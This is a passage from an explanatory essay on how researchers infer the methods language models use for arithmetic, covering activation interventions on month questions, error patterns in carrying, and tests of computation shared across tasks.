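The second result is harder to interpret because nobody knows which family is right for a given person, and two searches over the same data might end in different families by chance. The study is about how people choose between gambles, not how they split up problems, but it is evidence that a person's words can narrow down the possible methods when behaviour alone leaves several open. A model's chain of thought might be useful in the same way, as a source of hypotheses that other evidence has to confirm.

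### Intervening on the supposed step

The most direct way to confirm a model's method is to change an intermediate quantity and see whether the answer follows. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "what month is six months after August?" A person might count through the months, or add 6 to 8 and subtract 12. Earlier work had shown that models arrange the months in a circle in their activations, which suggested to researchers that the network might instead move six places around the circle.

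When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers at layer 18 of 32 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Two interventions support this. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied activations from the August question into an unrelated sum, it answered 14. Activations from questions whose answer was September produced 9 or 21 depending on the question, which showed that the network hadn't yet wrapped the number round the year.

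The copied activations sometimes produced 114 instead of 14, an error no person would make when thinking about months. The error makes sense if the network reads the sum mostly from dials with 100 marks or fewer, where 14 and 114 share the same position. Feucht and colleagues similarly explain that the sums in these questions are always small, so the model never needs to represent the hundreds.

Interventions can also mislead. Feucht and colleagues used an optimisation procedure to find the part of the activations to copy, and such a search may find a part that produces the desired change but that the network doesn't normally rely on. In a further experiment, they set the dials directly to a different sum, which worked only when they made the signal ten times its usual size.

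### Matching the errors

Mistakes are another by-product of a method, and researchers can collect them without access to a model's activations. But a mistake helps identify a method only if other methods are less likely to produce it. For example, someone who adds 36 and 59 and forgets to carry gets 85. So does a solver that knows the last digit is 5 but has estimated the sum as 89, since 85 is closer to 89 than 95 is.

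A sum without a carry separates the solver that forgets to carry from the one that estimates. For 32 + 54, the first correctly gets 86, while the second can still get 76 if its estimate is too low or 96 if it is too high.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models writing a total from left to right look only one digit ahead to decide whether there will be a carry. For example, in both 251 + 349 = 600 and 251 + 347 = 598, the hundreds add to 5 and the tens to 9, so a model that looks only as far as the tens can't tell whether the total starts with 5 or 6. Llama 3's accuracy dropped sharply on sums built to have this problem. People adding on paper avoid it because they start from the right.

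In newer and much stronger models, the mistakes still cluster around such borderline cases. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on sums of increasing length and sorted their errors. Two types accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model either shifted one number sideways against the other, or made a carrying error, in which it carried when a column added to 9 or failed to carry when it added to 10. The carrying errors mostly behaved as if each borderline column had the same small chance of going wrong, so the risk of an error grows with the number of such columns. For a person who carries on paper, a column that adds to 9 is no riskier than one that adds to 4, unless a carry arrives from the right.

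Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation for errors of this kind, based on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B. They propose that the network doesn't treat a carry as a whole number but estimates a continuous quantity from the columns to the right:

carry potential = (next column's sum ÷ 10) + (the following column's sum ÷ 100) + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add to 14 and the ones to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the true carry, 1. A slightly noisy estimate of 1.51 would still round down to 1, but an estimate of 0.98 could easily come out above 1 and give the wrong carry. Errors should therefore be common when the potential is close to a whole number and rare in between, and the researchers found that pattern. Most mistakes were also off by exactly one. Their evidence from activations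 largely shows where right and wrong answers lie, so the error pattern is the better reason to believe the account. A full test of human likeness would also require giving people the same sums.

### Altering the task

The other tasks a solver can do are also evidence of its method. If Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers when it works out months, it should use the same machinery for other tasks that involve adding. Feucht and colleagues found a set of 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that feed-forward block, that did the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Probes trained only on plain sums could also change the model's answers about months. This makes it less likely that their search had found only an artificial way to steer one task.

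The shared method also explains why most of the model's errors came when the answer wrapped past the end of the year. The model was right on 82% of the questions about months within a year's distance. The sum came out right in 63% of interventions, including on questions that the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", for example, the network could reach the correct sum of 30 and still fail to turn it into June. Someone who saw only the wrong month could not have known that the model had decomposed the problem correctly and failed at the second step.

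Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also turned up in unexpected places, including a list of academic references. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so its volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature helped to predict the last digit of that year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998. A person would probably copy the date from the article or look it up rather than calculate it.

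*A starting point for making sense of task structure* lists ways to test whether tasks share computation without guessing the steps beforehand. One is to train a model briefly on task X and see whether it gets better at task Y. Another is to switch off each component of the model in turn and compare how much this harms each task. If the same components matter for both, the tasks probably share some computation. Most of these measures are informative only when compared with results for other pairs of tasks.

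For the baker problem, the second method would compare the whole problem with "4 × 12", "48 − 30" and "18 ÷ 2", and also with "24 − 15". If the network takes the schoolbook route, the components that matter for 48 − 30 should also matter for the whole problem, and those that matter only for 24 − 15 should not. Subtractions probably share most of their components, so the difference might be too small to see, in which case replacing the network's 48 would be the better test.
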